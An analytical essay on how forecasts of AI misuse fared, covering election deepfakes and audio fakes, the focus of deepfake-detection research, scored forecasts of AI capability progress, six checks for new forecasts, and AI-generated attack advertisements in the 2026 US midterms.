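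The strongest counterexample is a fake audio clip of the politician Michal Šimečka, which spread online in September 2023 during the media silence before Slovakia's election. Its makers chose to release it when a rebuttal was hardest to broadcast. Nobody can establish how many votes it moved, but Raza thinks that if political fakes have changed any result, they were audio fakes. A forecaster who predicted a damaging fake video just before a close vote would have been right about the victim and perhaps the harm, but wrong about the medium.

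Daepp and colleagues describe another difference in form. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan worried less about single convincing fakes than about efforts to make an opinion look more common than it was. AI can help with that even if no single post is a believable fake, by rewording the same message hundreds of times so that the posts seem to come from different people and escape software that looks for copies.

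### A decade of research on one threat

The expectation of fake political videos also shaped research. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection published from 2017 to 2025, and 389 of them addressed a named threat.

| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Intimate images made by the victim's peers | 1 | 0.3% |
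| Fakes spread through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls | 0 | 0% |

Most of the harm Raza counts fell on victims of intimate imagery and voice fraud. Even the research on voices was mostly about finished recordings, so it is little help to someone deciding during a phone call whether to send money.

Raza attributes the mismatch partly to the data available. Researchers can easily collect and share videos of politicians and actors, but not sexual images of schoolgirls, which are often illegal to possess. Reviewers also like to see a new method tested on a familiar dataset. Of the 13 widely used datasets, ten contain videos of public figures and none contains intimate images made by peers.

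The exact percentages are uncertain because software sorted the papers by keyword without a separate manual check, and the selection under-represents conferences on security and human–computer interaction, where researchers often study these other harms. Public-figure video still dominates even when Raza assumes that every doubtful classification was wrong.

We should not expect detection research to cover each misuse in proportion to the harm it causes. A sexual deepfake harms its victim even if everyone knows the image is fake, so a detector is of limited use to them. Raza partly accepts this by asking for tools that help victims find and remove images. The neglect of live calls is better evidence of a wrong forecast, because the victim's decision during a call depends on whether the voice is real.

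### Whether preparation or poor measurement explains the quiet

Perhaps the predicted wave failed to arrive because people prepared for it. In February 2024 OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections. The New Republic lists prevention, detection and public awareness among its goals. Google and OpenAI later stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. Newsrooms prepared too. Axios' *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't* reports that after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, several quickly exposed a doctored photo of smiling Secret Service agents.

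Raza rejects this explanation. People, not detection software, identified the best-known fakes, including an Indonesian video that recreated the dead dictator Suharto and the robocall that cloned Biden's voice. The platforms' reports do not describe detectors working at the scale this explanation requires, and nobody has produced a record of dangerous fakes that a detector stopped.

These points are strong evidence against the idea that detectors prevented the wave, but weaker evidence against the idea that preparation in general did. When a chatbot refuses a request or a consultant decides not to risk a lawsuit, the fake is never made, so there is nothing to record. But deceivers also had cheap methods that didn't require AI. In one American collection of election falsehoods, fakes made without AI outnumbered AI-made ones seven to one. If safeguards had stopped many AI fakes, their makers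 could have used those methods instead, so the safeguards may have changed the technique more than the amount of deception.

Poor measurement explains the low counts better than it explains the lack of disasters. The dataset of 231 fakes covers one country but is three times the size of WIRED's worldwide collection, so WIRED must have missed many. Fakes in private messages are even harder to count. A fake that transformed a national campaign would probably have become known, but one that shifted the vote by half a percentage point probably would not, and that could be enough to decide a close race. The lack of a documented case therefore rules out the catastrophe that people predicted, but not smaller effects.

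### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI can do have tended to underestimate it. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
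| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

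Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he assumed progress would slow to a rate between its older and more recent ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her forecast also proved too low, within two months. In January she expected AI to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards could already complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, though the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

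Not all forecasts underestimated progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exact on FrontierMath and reasonably close on several other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the hacking test, which is the most relevant to misuse. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, put measured progress at 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and later at about 75%.

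Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. Those who underestimated how fast the technology would advance did not necessarily make the same mistake about its consequences.

### Does capability come early and harm in another form?

In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast both technical progress in AI and its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts mostly held up, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, while the forecasts about society mostly did not. Kokotajlo expected a surge in AI propaganda, which he now says happened on a smaller scale than he feared. He also expected AI persuasion to change people's political views, and says he was "probably just wrong" about that.

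Most forecasts of test scores in 2025 and 2026 fit the first half of the pattern, that capability arrives sooner than expected. The misuse warnings don't, because they tended to come too early. OpenAI worried about unskilled users of GPT-2 three years before such users had a suitable tool. Both errors can occur together because forecasters underestimate how quickly a model will become good enough, and then how long offenders take to get an easy tool, find a use for it and make money from it.

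The claim that harm takes another form is true of fake video but not of voice fraud or phishing. The good forecasts seem to differ from the bad ones in where the forecaster started. Impersonation and phishing were established crimes with a clear motive, and Brundage and colleagues asked how AI would make them cheaper. Election forecasters started from an impressive new ability and looked for the worst harm it might cause. Fake sexual images were also an old practice, so a forecaster who started from existing misuse would have included them in 2018.

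This explanation rests on only a few cases, which are not independent. For instance, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 study. The benchmark forecasts also cover a period of unusually fast progress, which may not last.

### Checks for a new forecast

The past errors suggest six checks:

1. Write down the date, form, victim and scale separately, with a probability for each.
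2. Start from what people already do without AI, and name the obstacle that AI removes. If a hired editor could do the same for $200, a free tool may change little.
3. Forecast the capability and the harm separately. The capability may well come before the median forecast, while the harm needs a wide range of dates.
4. Ask who is easiest to hurt. Private people have fewer defences than presidents, and news coverage will show less of what happens to them.
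5. List the preparations under way, and say what evidence would show that they had worked.
6. Choose the count that will settle the question, and find out what it misses.

AI systems can now give an inexpensive second opinion on forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Their performance on conditional questions is less certain. It is therefore safer to ask them "Will Congress pass a law on AI advertisements by 2028?" than "How much would such a law reduce deception?"

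### Attack advertisements in American elections

Political video is a good test of these checks because it returned in 2026. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the US midterm elections, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One, which eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes as "hyper-real", showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Most of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

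By this standard, the forecasts for 2024 were off by two years and wrong about the form the misuse would take. Forecasters had mostly imagined anonymous fakes spreading on social media, but the misuse came as paid advertising by candidates and political groups.

This misuse category covers realistic, unlabelled AI video that shows an opposing candidate doing or saying something that never happened. Misleading attack advertisements are much older than AI, but AI removes the need for real damaging footage. Campaigns pay to reach viewers, so distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan thought was the decisive obstacle, hardly applies. That is a good reason to expect these videos to become more common, even though anonymous fakes stayed rare in 2024.

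The technology is already good enough, so the remaining uncertainty is about sponsors, voters and rules. The fear of consequences that restrained Indian consultants in 2024 seems weaker in the United States, judging by the number of unlabelled advertisements. The American Prospect (2026) notes that state laws mostly require only disclosure. That may not be enough, since warnings remove only part of a fake's influence. An expert interviewed in the article wants platforms to renew the election commitments they made in 2024.

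Wesleyan's count can't yet show whether the category has crossed a harm threshold. It includes obvious fantasies, such as one of a candidate's party with Iranian leaders attacking a Star of David with scimitars. The project also considers its total "almost certainly" too low. Because the 2024 figure was so small, the 2,740-fold increase is a poor guide to the future rate of growth. News coverage can't settle the question either. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) and several other reports appeared within three weeks of one another, which suggests the topic was getting attention, but some of them repeat the same count.

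A forecast that someone could score might have three parts, with probabilities that are only a judgement:

| By the US election of 7 November 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sponsors pay to show at least 100 different advertisements of this kind during the 2028 campaign | 85% |
| In an independent survey about one of them, at least a fifth of those who saw it believe the event happened | 60% |
| A federal law that bans such advertisements or requires a label is in force | 15% |

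The first probability is high because the total for 2026 may already be near 100, depending on how many of the 220 were realistic and unlabelled. The second is lower because many viewers will distrust any attack on their own candidate, and because the survey may not happen. The third is low because members of Congress can benefit from these advertisements as well as be harmed by them.

The 2027 elections for governor allow an earlier check. If a total of 20 such advertisements appear in those elections, which involve far fewer races, the probability in the first forecast should rise to near certainty. Most states that want a rule in force by the autumn of 2028 will have to pass it that spring, so they need the count by about January.
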